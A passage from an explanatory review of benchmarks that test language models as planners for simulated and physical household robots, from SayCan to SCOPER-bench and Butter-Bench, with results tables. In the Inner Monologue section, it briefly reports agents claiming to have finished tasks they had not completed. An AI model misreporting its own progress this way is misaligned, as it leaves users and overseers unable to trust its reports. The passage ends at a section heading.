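TESS's split between a language model and a search algorithm responds to a common criticism, that language models write plausible plans without reliably checking that each step is possible. *LLM+P* (2023) reported that models planning alone failed to produce a workable plan for most of its robot problems. In its own method, the model translated the problem into PDDL, a conventional planner solved it, and the model translated the answer back. This found an optimal plan for most problems. The weakness may come partly from prompting. *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* (Sel, Jia and Jin, 2025) acknowledges that GPT-4 struggled to match people on Blocksworld, a puzzle about restacking blocks, but reports that with a better prompt, its models beat the human baseline without an outside planner.

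LLM+P needs a complete description of the problem, which an agent in an unfamiliar room doesn't have. TESS therefore has the model turn the instruction into conditions, such as "the potato is hot" and "the potato is on the table", and then suggest where to look until the agent has seen every object it needs. The model also writes a short Python function for each type of action, which predicts what the action changes. The search then tries out sequences of actions in this imagined room, starting with those that have the lowest value of

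f = (number of actions so far) + 3 × (number of conditions not yet met)

The 3 is a rough guess at how many actions each condition takes. In a VirtualHome test with a limit of 500 search steps, this rule raised the success rate to 78.5%, from 64.4% when trying the shortest sequences first. Letting the language model discard pointless actions, such as closing a drawer it had just opened, raised success only to 80.0% but halved the amount of searching.

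TESS's advantage depends on the type of task. On VirtualHome tasks of unfamiliar types it scored 74.7%, close to the 73.4% scored by the 2022 method, which writes the whole plan at once but sees the entire apartment. ALFWorld probably suits TESS unusually well because the game runs on PDDL rules and every action has a fixed result, so a search with the correct rules should rarely fail. Xu and colleagues list uncertain actions and changing surroundings among the things TESS does not handle.

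### LoTa-Bench: choosing from a menu

Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2024), in *LoTa-Bench*, moved the language model back into the AI2-THOR simulator but left it only the choice of skills. Their menu for ALFRED had 214 entries, such as "find an apple", "pick up the apple" and "open the fridge". At each step, the planner looks for the most probable skill:

sₜ = argmax p(s | i, s₀, …, sₜ₋₁), over all skills s on the menu

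Here i is the instruction and s₀ to sₜ₋₁ are the skills already used. The software lets the model write only words that continue an entry on the menu, so its wording does not have to be translated into allowed actions afterwards, as it was in the 2022 VirtualHome method.

The formula includes no image and, in the basic version, no report of whether the last skill worked. The planner can do without them because the simulator handles much of the task. Choi and colleagues assume that the agent already knows where every object is, reasoning that a real robot could explore the home and map it first. "Find an apple" then takes the agent to the nearest apple, and "put down" leaves the object on whatever surface the agent last visited.

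GPT-3 completed 21% of a sample of 208 ALFRED tasks in familiar rooms. GPT-4 completed 40%, in a slightly different set-up because OpenAI offered it only as a chat model. Choi and colleagues sorted GPT-3's 162 failures by cause. In 60% of them, it chose the wrong action or object, for example a pan when the task called for a pot. Only 13% happened because the planner could not see, as when it tried to take something out of a closed drawer.

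### EmbodiedBench's four environments

LoTa-Bench tested models that read text. By 2025 the leading models also accepted images, and Yang and colleagues built EmbodiedBench to find out what the images were worth. It has 1,128 tasks in four environments:

- **EB-ALFRED** (300 tasks) uses an improved version of LoTa-Bench's simulator. It numbers objects of the same kind, so the model can ask for "cabinet_2" and attempt tasks with two objects. The menu has between 171 and 298 skills, depending on how many objects there are.
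- **EB-Habitat** (300 tasks) runs in Habitat, another home simulator, with a menu of 70 skills. The robot can navigate only to furniture and other places that hold objects, so it has to go and look for a missing spatula.
- **EB-Navigation** (300 tasks) asks the agent to get as close as it can to an object in an AI2-THOR room. It has eight movements: 25 cm steps in four directions, quarter turns left and right, and tilting the camera up or down.
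- **EB-Manipulation** (228 tasks) uses a simulated robot arm at a table. The agent picks up, stacks and sorts objects or wipes the table, and gives each arm command as seven numbers.

Yang and colleagues also divided the tasks by the ability they were meant to test. The six subsets are easiest to follow through one EB-ALFRED chore, putting washed lettuce in the fridge:

- **Base** tasks give the instruction plainly.
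- **Common sense** tasks describe things indirectly. The fridge becomes a container that keeps food fresh for days.
- **Complex instruction** tasks surround the request with extra talk, for example about recipes.
- **Spatial awareness** tasks identify things by position, such as the cabinet under the sink.
- **Visual appearance** tasks identify things by colour or shape.
- **Long horizon** tasks need more actions, typically over 15 in EB-ALFRED.

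EB-Navigation has no spatial subset and EB-Manipulation has no long-horizon one.

The results here are from the first version of the paper, from February 2025, which tested 19 models. The version that Yang and colleagues published at the ICML conference that July tested 24. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on the two environments with menus, at 64.0% on EB-ALFRED and 68.0% on EB-Habitat. GPT-4o led the other two, with 57.7% in navigation and 28.9% in manipulation.

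### What the images were worth

Yang and colleagues ran GPT-4o again without any images:

| Environment | What the model commands | With images | Without images |
|---|---|---|---|
| EB-ALFRED | Skills | 56.3% | 58.0% |
| EB-Habitat | Skills | 59.0% | 56.0% |
| EB-Navigation | Single movements | 57.7% | 17.4% |
| EB-Manipulation | Arm positions | 28.9% | 16.2% |

On EB-ALFRED, GPT-4o completed five more of the 300 tasks without images than with them, a difference small enough to be chance. In the environments with low-level actions, removing the images reduced its successes by 70% in navigation and 44% in manipulation. The paper's statement that removing vision cuts low-level performance by 40% to 70% is based on these GPT-4o results alone. The smaller GPT-4o-mini scored slightly higher on manipulation without images (6.6% against 4.8%), but both scores are too low for the difference to mean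 much.

To see why a blind agent can do well on EB-ALFRED, consider the lettuce again. A good sequence is to find the lettuce, pick it up, find the sink, put it down, turn the tap on and off, pick the lettuce up, find the fridge, open it, put the lettuce in and close the door. A model can write all of this from the instruction and the menu. An image could add three kinds of information, and the text already supplies most of it:

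- *What is in the room.* The menu names the objects, down to "cabinet_2".
- *Where things are.* The prompt tells the model that "find" always works if the object is in the scene, and the simulator takes the agent there.
- *Whether the last action worked.* The simulator reports this in text, often with the reason, such as that the robot is already holding something.

Text feedback seems to matter more than the picture. On the 50 base tasks, GPT-4o's success rate fell by 10 points when Yang and colleagues removed the feedback, and from 64% to around 40% when they removed the ten worked examples from the prompt.

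GPT-4o did slightly better without images on the visual appearance subset, where sight should matter most. The gap was 6 points, or three of 50 tasks, in both EB-ALFRED and EB-Habitat. The menu probably explains this too. If the instruction mentions a small red object with a green top, a model that can read the list of objects may guess that it means the strawberry.

In EB-Habitat, the menu reveals a little less, and the robot has to visit places to discover what is on them. Without images, GPT-4o's overall score barely changed, but its score on long-horizon tasks, which often involve several objects, dropped from 64% to 36%.

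EB-Navigation has no "go to the laptop" command. The model has to judge from the image that the laptop is ahead and to the left, and the only other feedback is whether each movement succeeded. In long-horizon tasks, the target starts out of view. GPT-4o found it 55% of the time with images and never without them.

EB-Manipulation requires more precision, but Yang and colleagues gave the models considerable help. They divided the table space into 100 steps along each axis, drew numbered boxes around the objects in the image, and listed each numbered object's coordinates in text. Software then planned the arm's path to whatever position the model chose. Without the boxes, GPT-4o's score on base tasks dropped from 39.6% to 27.1%. The coordinates probably explain how GPT-4o scored 16% without images, since it could guess which listed position held the right object and send the gripper there.

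GPT-4o also received few images, because it usually wrote several actions per call. An average EB-ALFRED run took about 16 actions but only 4 or 5 calls, each with a new image. The figures for EB-Manipulation were about 13 actions and fewer than 3 calls. A model that wrote fewer actions per call might have benefited more from the images.

Yang and colleagues examined 110 of GPT-4o's failures, ten from each subset of EB-ALFRED and EB-Manipulation. Misperception caused 4% of the errors in EB-ALFRED and 33% in EB-Manipulation. Most of the EB-ALFRED errors came from leaving out steps, trying impossible actions, failing to notice earlier mistakes or stopping too soon. The EmbodiedBench project page shows a run in which the agent should have gone to find "Book_2" but kept handling the first book.

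Errors like that one suggest the model had lost track of its own progress. In *RoboAgent*, Xu, Zheng and Mu (2026) tried to fix this through training. Their model breaks planning into narrower questions, such as where to search next, whether the target is in view and why the last action failed, and answers each separately. The simulator's internal records supply the right answers during training, but at test time the agent has only its camera and the instruction.

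### Planning and manipulation scores in late 2026

The models in EmbodiedBench's first tables are now about two years old. The 157 planning tasks on which Astra scored 80% belong to a larger test from October 2026, the Embodied Agent Arena of Huang and colleagues, which also has 182 manipulation tasks. Here are six of its ten models:

| Model | Planning | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Astra (OpenAI) | 80.3% | 41.8% |
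| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 70.1% | 44.0% |
| Fable (Anthropic) | 63.7% | 24.7% |
| Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 48.4% | 47.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (open weights) | 31.2% | 20.9% |
| Qwen-27B (open weights) | 19.1% | 11.0% |

The Arena draws its tasks from many sources, so the rise from GPT-4o's 28.9% to Opus 5.5's 47.8% doesn't measure progress on a fixed test. Each model attempted each task once, and the top three manipulation scores are too close to rank with confidence.

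Planning scores are still higher than manipulation scores for all ten models, usually by a wide margin, though Opus 5.5's two scores are almost equal. Opus 5.5 ranked first at manipulation and tied for fourth at planning, so a model's score for choosing household actions from a menu is a poor guide to how well it would control a robot arm.

Some of the failures Huang and colleagues describe don't clearly belong to either skill. One agent sensibly chose to place an object in a sink, but gave the command for the outer fixture instead of the basin. Others moved the gripper precisely but didn't grasp the object.

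## PARTNR and SCOPER: household tests in which actions can fail unannounced

An agent in ALFWorld or EmbodiedBench gets some sign of whether each command worked, even if only the message "Nothing happens". A robot in a real kitchen often gets no such message. If a mug slips out of its gripper, the planner can find out only by noticing the mug on the floor in a camera image. PARTNR, a benchmark from Meta, measured how much less often a planner succeeds when the skills and perception it depends on can fail. SCOPER-bench, from late 2026, deliberately causes such failures so that researchers can tell the planner's mistakes from the controller's.

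### PARTNR: a robot that shares the chores

*PARTNR* (Chang, Chhablani and colleagues, 2024) puts a simulated Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, in a house with a simulated person. The two receive a joint instruction, such as "wash the dishes and then put them on the shelves". Only the person can wash, fill or switch on anything, so the robot's planner has to work out which parts of the job the robot can do. Some tasks also specify the order of the steps or where objects must be placed relative to each other.

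PARTNR has 100,000 tasks in 60 houses in the Habitat simulator. A Llama model wrote most of the instructions, and another wrote the programs that check success. People corrected the 1,000 tasks in each of the validation and test sets. A task has an average of 4.7 conditions to satisfy.

The main planner was Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, using ReAct. It read a text description of the rooms, the furniture and the objects found so far, and chose skills such as exploring a room or picking something up. A second copy of the model played the person. Chang and colleagues then replaced the idealised parts one at a time:

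| Robot's skills | Description of the house | Tasks completed | Average simulation steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | Exact, from the simulator | 73% | 3,295 |
| Learned by neural networks | Exact, from the simulator | 57% | 6,495 |
| Learned by neural networks | Built from colour and depth images | 30% | 12,491 |

The planner was the same in all three rows. With learned skills, it struggled to recover from a failed grasp or an incomplete search of a room. With learned perception, it also had to work from a description that might call a shelf a table or put a living-room table in the bedroom, and it rarely corrected such mistakes. Some of the lost tasks may have been beyond any planner, because no plan will succeed if the robot can't grasp the cup it needs to move, but these results don't show how many.

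Chang and colleagues also had 129 people try the tasks with a keyboard and mouse. People working alone completed 93%. The paper compares this with the robot's 30%, but the people did not depend on the robot's learned skills or object detector. Comparing people with Llama's 73%, achieved with perfect skills and perception, gives a better measure of the gap in planning. Coordinating with a partner doesn't explain that gap, because one copy of Llama working alone also completed 73%.

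Real people did not gain much from the robot's help:

| Who did the chores | Tasks completed | Average steps | Share of the work done by the partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 93% | 3,047 | – |
| Two people | 93% | 2,370 | 59% |
| A person and a robot run by the 70-billion model | 91% | 4,268 | 16% |
| A person and a robot run by a fine-tuned 8-billion model | 92% | 3,443 | 26% |

People made up for the robots' mistakes, so success stayed above 90%, but both robots slowed people down. The smaller model, trained on the larger one's successful runs, was the better partner, probably because it produced answers 8.6 times faster.

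Two copies of Llama working together were also slower than one working alone, averaging 3,295 steps against 2,519. They repeated each other's work and moved objects unrelated to the task. When a single model controlled both agents, the average fell to 2,298 steps.

Later work on PARTNR has often kept the easier conditions. *Observe, Share, or Predict?* (2026), which studies what partners should know about each other, uses perfect skills and exact perception throughout. That is reasonable for studying coordination, but its success rates don't measure how well a planner handles a failed grasp.

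### SCOPER-bench: one controller for every model

When a PARTNR robot with learned skills fails, the planner and the controller may share the blame. Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPER*, removed this ambiguity by giving every planner the same controller and deciding in advance when it would fail. (They call the planner "System 2" and the controller "System 1".)

The controller follows fixed rules. It finds a path to the mug, and when the planner sends a pick-up command, it updates the simulator so that the robot is holding the mug. Its only errors are the ones that Wei and colleagues inject.

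Here is one run, slightly shortened, in which the agent had to put a plant pot in a cabinet:

| Planner's command | What happened |
|---|---|
| Go to the plant pot; pick it up | The robot holds the pot |
| Go to the cabinet; open it | The cabinet is open |
| Put the pot in the cabinet | **The pot lands beside the cabinet** |
| Look for the plant pot | The images show where it fell |
| Go to the pot; pick it up | The robot holds the pot again |
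| Go to the cabinet; put the pot in | The pot is in the cabinet |

After each command, the planner receives images and a text message that the call has finished. The message is the same even if the pot lands on the floor or the controller rejects the command. Movement and search commands return up to eight images, while handling an object returns one from before the action and one from after. A planner that assumed its third command had worked would have stopped there and failed.

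The benchmark has 870 tasks in two sets of simulated homes, BEHAVIOR and ProcTHOR. BEHAVIOR looks more realistic, and ProcTHOR's houses are computer-generated. Many tasks leave out information that the agent has to find by looking. For example, the agent may be told to clean the dishware that needs cleaning, but not which dishes are dirty. In another task, it must close a cabinet if it contains dishware and otherwise leave it open, and the cabinet may start open or closed. The planner can't get these tasks right by following a standard procedure for the chore.

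Injected failures occur in 180 tasks. In 120 of them, a skill goes wrong once: the robot loses its grip, drops an object beside its destination, opens or closes a container only partway, walks to the wrong object, or stops short of the right one. In the other 60, the home changes while the agent works. A cabinet closes again, a clean bowl gets dirty, or an object moves. Each of the 180 tasks is paired with one that has the same home, instruction and starting state but no failure, so comparing the two shows how much the failure reduces success.

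An agent has 24 calls for an ordinary task, more for tasks that combine several chores, and extra calls where it has to recover from a failure. It succeeds only if it issues a stop command and every goal is then true in the simulator. Before including a task, Wei and colleagues checked that a program with full access to the simulator could solve it using the same skills. Ten people then attempted all the tasks with the same images, commands and limits as the models, and completed 95.4% of them.

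### Results with and without sight

In the easier of two modes, the planner names a type of object, such as "drawer", and the controller chooses which one, preferring the one the task requires. This helps because 46.9% of the tasks have more than one object of a type they need. In the harder mode, the planner must point to the object in one of its images and can't ask the controller to look for something by name, so it gets three times as many calls.

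These are the results for five of the ten models, averaged over three runs:

| Agent | Naming objects | Pointing at objects | Naming objects, with black images |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95.4% | 95.6% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 42.1% | 36.6% | 6.1% |
| Gemini-3.8-flash (Google) | 27.7% | 23.9% | 4.3% |
| InternVL3.5-38B (open weights) | 21.6% | 19.3% | 7.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B (open weights) | 18.5% | 15.1% | 6.4% |
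| Embodied-R1.5 (trained for robots) | 8.2% | 3.3% | 5.2% |

GPT-4o did no worse on EB-ALFRED without images, but on SCOPER-bench, replacing the images with black ones cut GPT-6 Astra's successes by six-sevenths. It still carried out 41.5% of the actions in the reference solutions, compared with 70.5% with the real images. A model can work out from the instruction that a dirty dish should go to the sink and then to the cupboard, but not which dish is dirty or whether it reached the cupboard.

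Text descriptions were a poor substitute for the images. Astra captioned each image without knowing the task, and Astra as the planner completed 14.1% of tasks using only those captions.

Having to point at objects lowered Astra's score by 5.5 points overall, and by 8.9 on tasks with several objects of the same type. Pointing itself was not the main difficulty, since Astra chose and marked a correct object 88% of the time in a separate test on images from the reference solutions. The four models trained specifically for robots pointed about as well as general models of similar size and were no better at completing tasks.

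### Judging whether an action worked

Wei and colleagues then gave the planners true information from the simulator, one kind at a time. Listing the objects in view with their states and positions, such as an open drawer or a mug on the table, raised GPT-6 Astra's success rate by 2.1 points. Telling it only whether its last action had achieved the intended effect raised the rate by 6.8 points. For all ten models, learning the outcome of the last action helped at least three times as much as learning the true states of visible objects.

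A list of true states often shows whether an action worked, too. If the planner has just put a mug in the cabinet and the list has the mug on the floor, the placement failed. But the planner has to make that comparison itself, and the list leaves out anything outside the current view. Wei and colleagues warn that the two kinds of help differ in how directly they help with the task, so the gains do not prove that models are better at seeing a scene than at judging whether an action worked. The gains do suggest that a planner would be noticeably more useful if its robot could reliably detect its own failures. Even then, Astra would have completed just under half the tasks.

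GPT-6 Astra completed 72.8% of the twin tasks with action failures switched off and 59.6% with them on. Both figures are above its overall 42.1% because most of these tasks have a single goal, such as putting one object in one place. Some runs went wrong before the failure was due to occur. In the runs where it did occur, Astra completed the task 70.8% of the time.

Weaker models recovered from some kinds of failure much more often than from others. Embodied-R1.5 completed the task after 74% of partial openings but only 6% of slipped grasps. A second "open" command probably finishes opening a drawer, so a model can recover by repeating the command, without detecting the failure. After a slipped grasp, the model has to detect that its hand is empty and find the object. Each kind of failure has only 20 tasks, so the percentages are rough.

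### Stopping early, or never stopping

In the basic set-up, every failed run ended because the planner either stopped before meeting the goals or ran out of calls. Early stops accounted for 30% of Astra's failed runs and between 44% and 55% of the other models'. For example, a planner might turn off the running tap and stop without checking for an open cabinet.

Task length was not the only reason that runs ran out of calls. In up to 11.7% of all its runs, Astra met every goal at some point but failed because it did not stop, and in some of these it later undid the work. Early and late stopping probably both happen because the planner does not track which requirements it has already met.

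About a third of failed runs also contained the same command at least three times in a row. This is partly because the interface returns the same message whether a command is rejected or succeeds. But even when Wei and colleagues told the planners whether each action had worked, 22% to 26% of failed runs contained such repeats. In the ordinary runs, between a third and a half of the repeated commands were for something the robot had already done.

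### A harness for the three failures

SCOPER-harness is an attempt to fix early stopping, misjudged outcomes and repetition without training the model. It has three parts:

- **Memory and an agenda.** The model keeps notes on the objects it has seen, linked to the images that support them, and a list of requirements. If the instruction is to turn off any running taps, seeing water adds a job to the list. The job stays open until an image shows that the water has stopped.
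- **Checking.** After each movement or manipulation, the model compares the images from before and after with the effect it expected, and answers success, failure or uncertain. A failure keeps the requirement open.
- **Limits.** Ordinary code restricts repetition. While the agent makes no progress, for example, it may scan at most twice for the same target. When it reaches a limit, it must choose a different kind of command.

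Wei and colleagues tuned the harness on Qwen3.8-27B, using a separate set of tasks. They then removed its parts to see what each contributed:

| Qwen3.8-27B with | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No harness | 18.5% |
| Limits only | 22.4% |
| Memory and checking, no limits | 23.9% |
| Checking and limits, no memory | 25.9% |
| Memory and limits, no checking | 34.2% |
| Full harness | 37.3% |

The limits alone added 3.9 points, and memory with checking added 5.4. Together they added 18.8, about twice the sum of the separate gains. With only memory and checking, the model stopped early less often, but in 56% of runs it kept looking around until its calls ran out. Adding the limits forced it to act on what it had found.

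Checking contributed least to the total, at 3.1 points, but it accounted for the improvement in recovery. The full harness raised the share of triggered failures that Qwen overcame by 21.3 points, but without checking, that share was slightly lower than with no harness. Nearly all of the benefit came on BEHAVIOR's more realistic images, in which the effects of an action are probably harder to see.

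The same harness improved all five models that Wei and colleagues tested. It raised InternVL3.5-38B's completion rate by 22.5 points to 44.1%, slightly above GPT-6 Astra's rate without the harness. Astra gained only 4.8 points because it already stopped early less often and recovered more often than the others. On this benchmark, then, adding good software to a mid-sized open model can help as much as switching to a much stronger model. With the harness, Qwen used 41% more tokens and took about twice as long per task.

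Some of the gain may not carry over to other tests, because Wei and colleagues generated the tuning tasks and the test tasks from the same 35 templates. The two sets contained different tasks, but a harness built around the common failures of one set of chores should do well on more chores of the same kind.

### What SCOPER still leaves out

SCOPER-bench has no contact physics. The controller moves objects by changing their recorded positions, so a plate never slides off a stack and a knife is never at a bad angle. Failures are also mild, since a dropped object always lands within the robot's reach and nothing breaks. Each failure has a solution that the reference program has already carried out, whereas a learned controller could fail in the same way every time.

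The evidence from real robots is limited to recordings. Wei and colleagues asked the models for the next command at 2,387 points in 200 demonstrations from a public dataset. Qwen chose the right command and target 48.0% of the time without the harness and 58.4% with it. Astra scored 72.1% without it. At points that followed a natural mishap, the harness raised Qwen's score from 35.6% to 45.7%.

No robot carried out these answers. The model also received the correct history at each point, so it never had to deal with the consequences of its own mistakes. The test supports the claim that the harness helps with camera images from real robots, but it is weak evidence about whether a robot would finish its chores.

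### SIMMER: plans that run and still go wrong

Every failure injected in SCOPER shows up in an image, so a planner can find it by looking carefully, but some household mistakes aren't visible. *SIMMER* (Lu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) tested plans for 100 recipes in a text-only simulation of a kitchen that also tracks contamination and appliances left on. If a robot cuts raw chicken and then uses the same board for salad, every action works, but the salad is unsafe.

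At most 17% of any model's plans were free of errors. Hidden errors of this kind appeared in 29% of the plans by Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the six models on this measure, and in 56% of those by GPT-5.4, the worst. Other hidden errors were less serious, such as leaving the fridge open. Lu and colleagues decided what counted as a hidden error.

Step-by-step feedback reduced only the visible errors. GPT-5.4 averaged 1.75 blocked actions per plan when it wrote the whole plan at once, and 0.06 when it used ReAct and saw the result of each action, but its hidden errors rose from 1.11 to 1.98 per plan. The kitchen gave no signal when the board became contaminated, and the extra actions the model took while correcting its plan created more chances to contaminate something. Inner Monologue, another method that feeds results back to the planner, had the same problem.

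GPT-5.4 planned better when asked to predict the effects of each action and check for hazards before committing to it. Hidden errors fell to 0.34 per plan, and the share of plans with no errors at all rose from 13% to 54%. Most of the drop in hidden errors came from the hazard check, since keeping track of the kitchen's state without looking for dangers left them at 1.13 per plan.

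## SayCan and Butter-Bench: language models on physical robots

In SCOPER-bench, a dropped mug always lands within the robot's reach because Wei and colleagues wrote the failure that way. A physical robot can fail in ways that nobody planned for. For SayCan, in 2022, Google had a language model direct a one-armed robot in an office kitchen and measured how often the plans were right and how often the robot finished the job. For Butter-Bench, in 2025, Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models on practical work, had newer models direct a robot with no arm.

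### SayCan: what is useful and what is possible

*Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) explains the purpose of its method, SayCan, with an example in which a person says "I spilled my drink, can you help?" and a language model suggests a vacuum cleaner. The suggestion is reasonable, but the robot may not have a vacuum cleaner. The 2022 VirtualHome method replaced each unusable step with the nearest allowed action, but that action may still be impossible at the time, for example if it requires a sponge that is in another room.

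SayCan gives the robot a list of skills, each with a short label such as "pick up the sponge". Before every step, it scores each skill in two ways:

- The language model scores how useful the skill would be. The software gives the model the instruction and the steps so far, then reads off how probable the model finds each label as the next step.
- A value function, a separate neural network, scores how likely the robot is to complete the skill from its current state, using the camera image.

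The robot takes the skill with the highest product:

next skill = argmax p(ℓ | i) × p(c | s, ℓ), over all skills on the list

Here i is the instruction, ℓ is the skill's label, s is the current state and c is the event that the robot completes the skill. Multiplying the two probabilities makes sense if a failed skill contributes nothing to the task, as Ahn and colleagues assume. SayCan then adds the chosen skill's label to the record and repeats the process until "done" has the highest score.

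SayCan learns the value function by reinforcement learning, in which a controller practises a skill and receives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The value of a state is the average reward the controller can expect from it, which therefore equals the probability of success. Most of the practice took place in a simulator. Ahn and colleagues found that controllers trained by copying demonstrations were more reliable, so a skill's score could come from a different controller than the one that moved the robot.

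Suppose the robot is standing by the door, with no sponge in view, and someone asks for help with a spill. With invented numbers, three skills might score as follows, with usefulness first and chance of success second:

| Skill | First step | Second step |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.50 × 0.05 = 0.025 | 0.70 × 0.80 = **0.56** |
| Find a sponge | 0.30 × 0.90 = **0.27** | 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.045 |
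| Go to the table | 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.095 | 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.095 |

On usefulness alone, the robot would try to pick up the sponge at once, and its gripper would close on air. The value function gives that skill 0.05 because the image shows no sponge, so "find a sponge" wins. Once the robot has found the sponge, both scores for picking it up rise, and that skill wins the second step. (The usefulness scores don't add up to 1 because the other skills on the list share the rest.)

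The language model never sees the kitchen. Everything SayCan takes from the robot's surroundings comes through the value function.

### 101 instructions in two kitchens

The robot had an arm with a two-fingered gripper on a mobile base, and the language model was Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters. Ahn and colleagues list 551 skills, such as picking up objects, placing them and opening drawers, but in the experiment they used those that worked best and combined most easily. The test involved 15 objects and five known locations.

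The 101 instructions ranged from "Let go of the coke can" to requests that took more than ten skills. The robot attempted them in the mock kitchen where it had learned its skills and in the real office kitchen that the mock one copied. Three people judged whether each plan would achieve the instruction, and three judged whether the robot had achieved it. In each case, two of the three had to agree.

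| Version | Correct plan | Instruction completed |
|---|---|---|
| SayCan, mock kitchen | 84% | 74% |
| SayCan, real kitchen | 81% | 60% |
| Language model alone, no value function | 67% | – |
| Language model's own wording, mapped to the nearest skill | 74% | – |
| No language model, instruction goes straight to the controller | – | 0% |
| No language model, instruction mapped to the nearest known command | – | 9% |

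Assuming every completed instruction had a correct plan, the robot carried out about 88% of its correct plans in the mock kitchen and 74% in the real one. Planning was almost as accurate in the real kitchen, because PaLM read the same text in both places, but execution declined much more. On plainly worded requests such as "Move the rice chips to the far counter", 93% of plans were correct in both kitchens, but the robot completed 87% of the requests in the mock kitchen and 47% in the real one.

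The value function mattered most on 11 instructions that tested whether the system took the robot's situation into account, for example when it already had the can in its gripper. SayCan planned seven of these correctly, compared with two for the language model alone. Over all 101 instructions, the value function cut the planning error rate from 33% to 16%. Ahn and colleagues write in their introduction that this kind of grounding "nearly doubles the performance", which is more than their planning figures support.

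The same robot also did worse with FLAN, an older and weaker Google language model with 137 billion parameters. It planned 70% of the instructions correctly and completed 61%.

Ahn and colleagues attribute 65% of SayCan's errors to the language model, PaLM, and 35% to the value function. On long tasks, PaLM often stopped too soon, bringing one object but not the other. GPT-6 Astra still made the same kind of mistake on SCOPER-bench four years later. PaLM also struggled with negation, as in a request for a snack that isn't an apple, although it handled some such requests when prompted to write a short explanation before choosing.

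### The fixed list and the missing check

SayCan can use only the skills on its list. Each new skill needs a controller, a value function, a label and an example for the prompt. Ahn and colleagues added skills for drawers. The system planned all 21 requests involving a drawer correctly but completed 33% of them, because the drawer controllers often failed when the robot had to use several in a row. They say the system's main bottleneck is the range and reliability of its skills.

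SayCan also has no direct check on whether a skill worked. Suppose the sponge slips out of the gripper. The record still contains "pick up the sponge", so the language model might give that step only 0.05 and driving to the person 0.70. The sponge is visible on the counter, so the value function might still give the grasp 0.80, for a product of 0.04. If it gives driving to the person 0.90, that product is 0.63, and the robot arrives with an empty gripper.

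### Inner Monologue: feeding the results back

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2022), in *Inner Monologue*, addressed this problem by adding the result of each step to the language model's prompt as text. (The lead author, Wenlong Huang, also led the VirtualHome study.) They tried several kinds of feedback:

- *Success detection* reports whether the last skill worked.
- *Scene description* lists the objects in view or the parts of the goal that the robot has already achieved.
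- *Answers to questions* come from a person when the model asks something, such as which drink the user wants.

In the slipped-sponge example, the record would now include a line reporting the failed grasp, and the language model would probably choose to grasp the sponge again.

Huang and colleagues tested the idea in SayCan's kitchen, with the same kind of robot, PaLM and value functions. A trained image classifier supplied the success reports. In half of the conditions, a person interfered so that a skill failed. These are the results across 120 evaluations:

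| Tasks | SayCan | With success reports | With success reports and object lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handling objects | 50.0% | 62.5% | 75.0% |
| Handling and driving | 50.0% | 50.0% | 75.0% |
| Drawers | 83.3% | 83.3% | 100.0% |
| Handling objects, with interference | 12.5% | 25.0% | 33.3% |
| Handling and driving, with interference | 0.0% | 25.0% | 75.0% |
| Drawers, with interference | 0.0% | 44.4% | 44.4% |
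| All | 30.8% | 48.7% | 60.4% |

The 120 evaluations seem to cover all three methods, which would mean about seven runs for each figure in the upper rows. The individual rows are therefore rough, but the overall trend is clear. SayCan almost never recovered from interference, while a line of text about the failure often made the robot try again.

The last column overstates what the robot could do by itself, because a person supplied the object lists. 48.7% is a fairer figure for an automatic system.

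Huang and colleagues did automate both kinds of feedback on another physical robot, an arm that moved objects on a table with a suction gripper. The arm had to finish a stack of blocks or sort fruit from bottles, with ten runs per task and small random errors added to its movements. It completed 20% of the runs when the planner listed the objects only once, at the start. This rose to 45% when the list was updated after every step, 40% when success reports were added instead, and 90% with both. The updated list included objects that had been hidden at the start, while the success reports prompted the planner to repeat failed grasps.

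Feedback can also be wrong. If the detector misses a success, the robot repeats a finished step. If it reports a success that didn't happen, the planner continues with incorrect information about the room. Huang and colleagues also saw the language model ignore correct feedback and plan steps with objects that weren't there.

That last problem persists in newer models. *From Language to Action* (Shaji, Huppertz and colleagues, 2026) tested them on a simulated household robot whose tools reported in text whether each action had worked. The agents still sometimes claimed to have finished tasks that they had not, even though the simulator made grasping easy by attaching an object to the arm whenever the arm came close enough.

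### Butter-Bench: delivering butter without an arm

*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tests language models on a TurtleBot 4, a research robot with the wheeled base of a robot vacuum, a camera, a laser scanner and a tray. The model works in a ReAct loop and can choose commands such as driving a given distance, rotating, taking a photo, viewing a map, navigating to a point on the map, waiting and docking. It can also exchange messages with people on Slack, an office chat program.

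The whole job is to "pass the butter". Sharrock and colleagues broke it into five subtasks:

1. *Find the packages.* The robot leaves its dock, goes to the exit and locates the packages that someone has left there.
2. *Identify the butter.* The model works out from photos which package probably contains butter. One paper bag has a label about keeping food cold.
3. *Notice an absence.* The robot takes the butter to a user who has moved away from the place marked on the map. The model has to notice this and ask where the user is, or keep looking.
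4. *Wait for pick-up.* The robot stays until the user confirms having taken the butter.
5. *Plan a route.* The robot goes to the kitchen, but no single navigation command may cover more than four metres.

In a sixth test, the robot must do the whole job in one run within 15 minutes, without the four-metre limit. Each model attempted each test five times. Three people who did not know the tasks or the layout in advance did the same tests by remote control with the same commands.

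| Who directed the robot | Find | Identify | Absence | Wait | Route | Whole job | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100% | 100% | 100% | 67% | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 40% | 0% | 20% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 20% | 60% | 40% | 37% |
| GPT-5 | 60% | 60% | 0% | 20% | 0% | 40% | 30% |
| Gemini ER 1.5 | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% | 20% | 0% | 27% |
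| Grok 4 | 20% | 80% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 40% | 23% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |

The best model succeeded in 12 of its 30 runs and the second best in 11, so the ranking of the leading models is unreliable. The gap between the models and people is far too large to be chance. Butter-Bench's comparison with people is also fairer than PARTNR's, because the people used the same robot and commands as the models.

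### How the models failed

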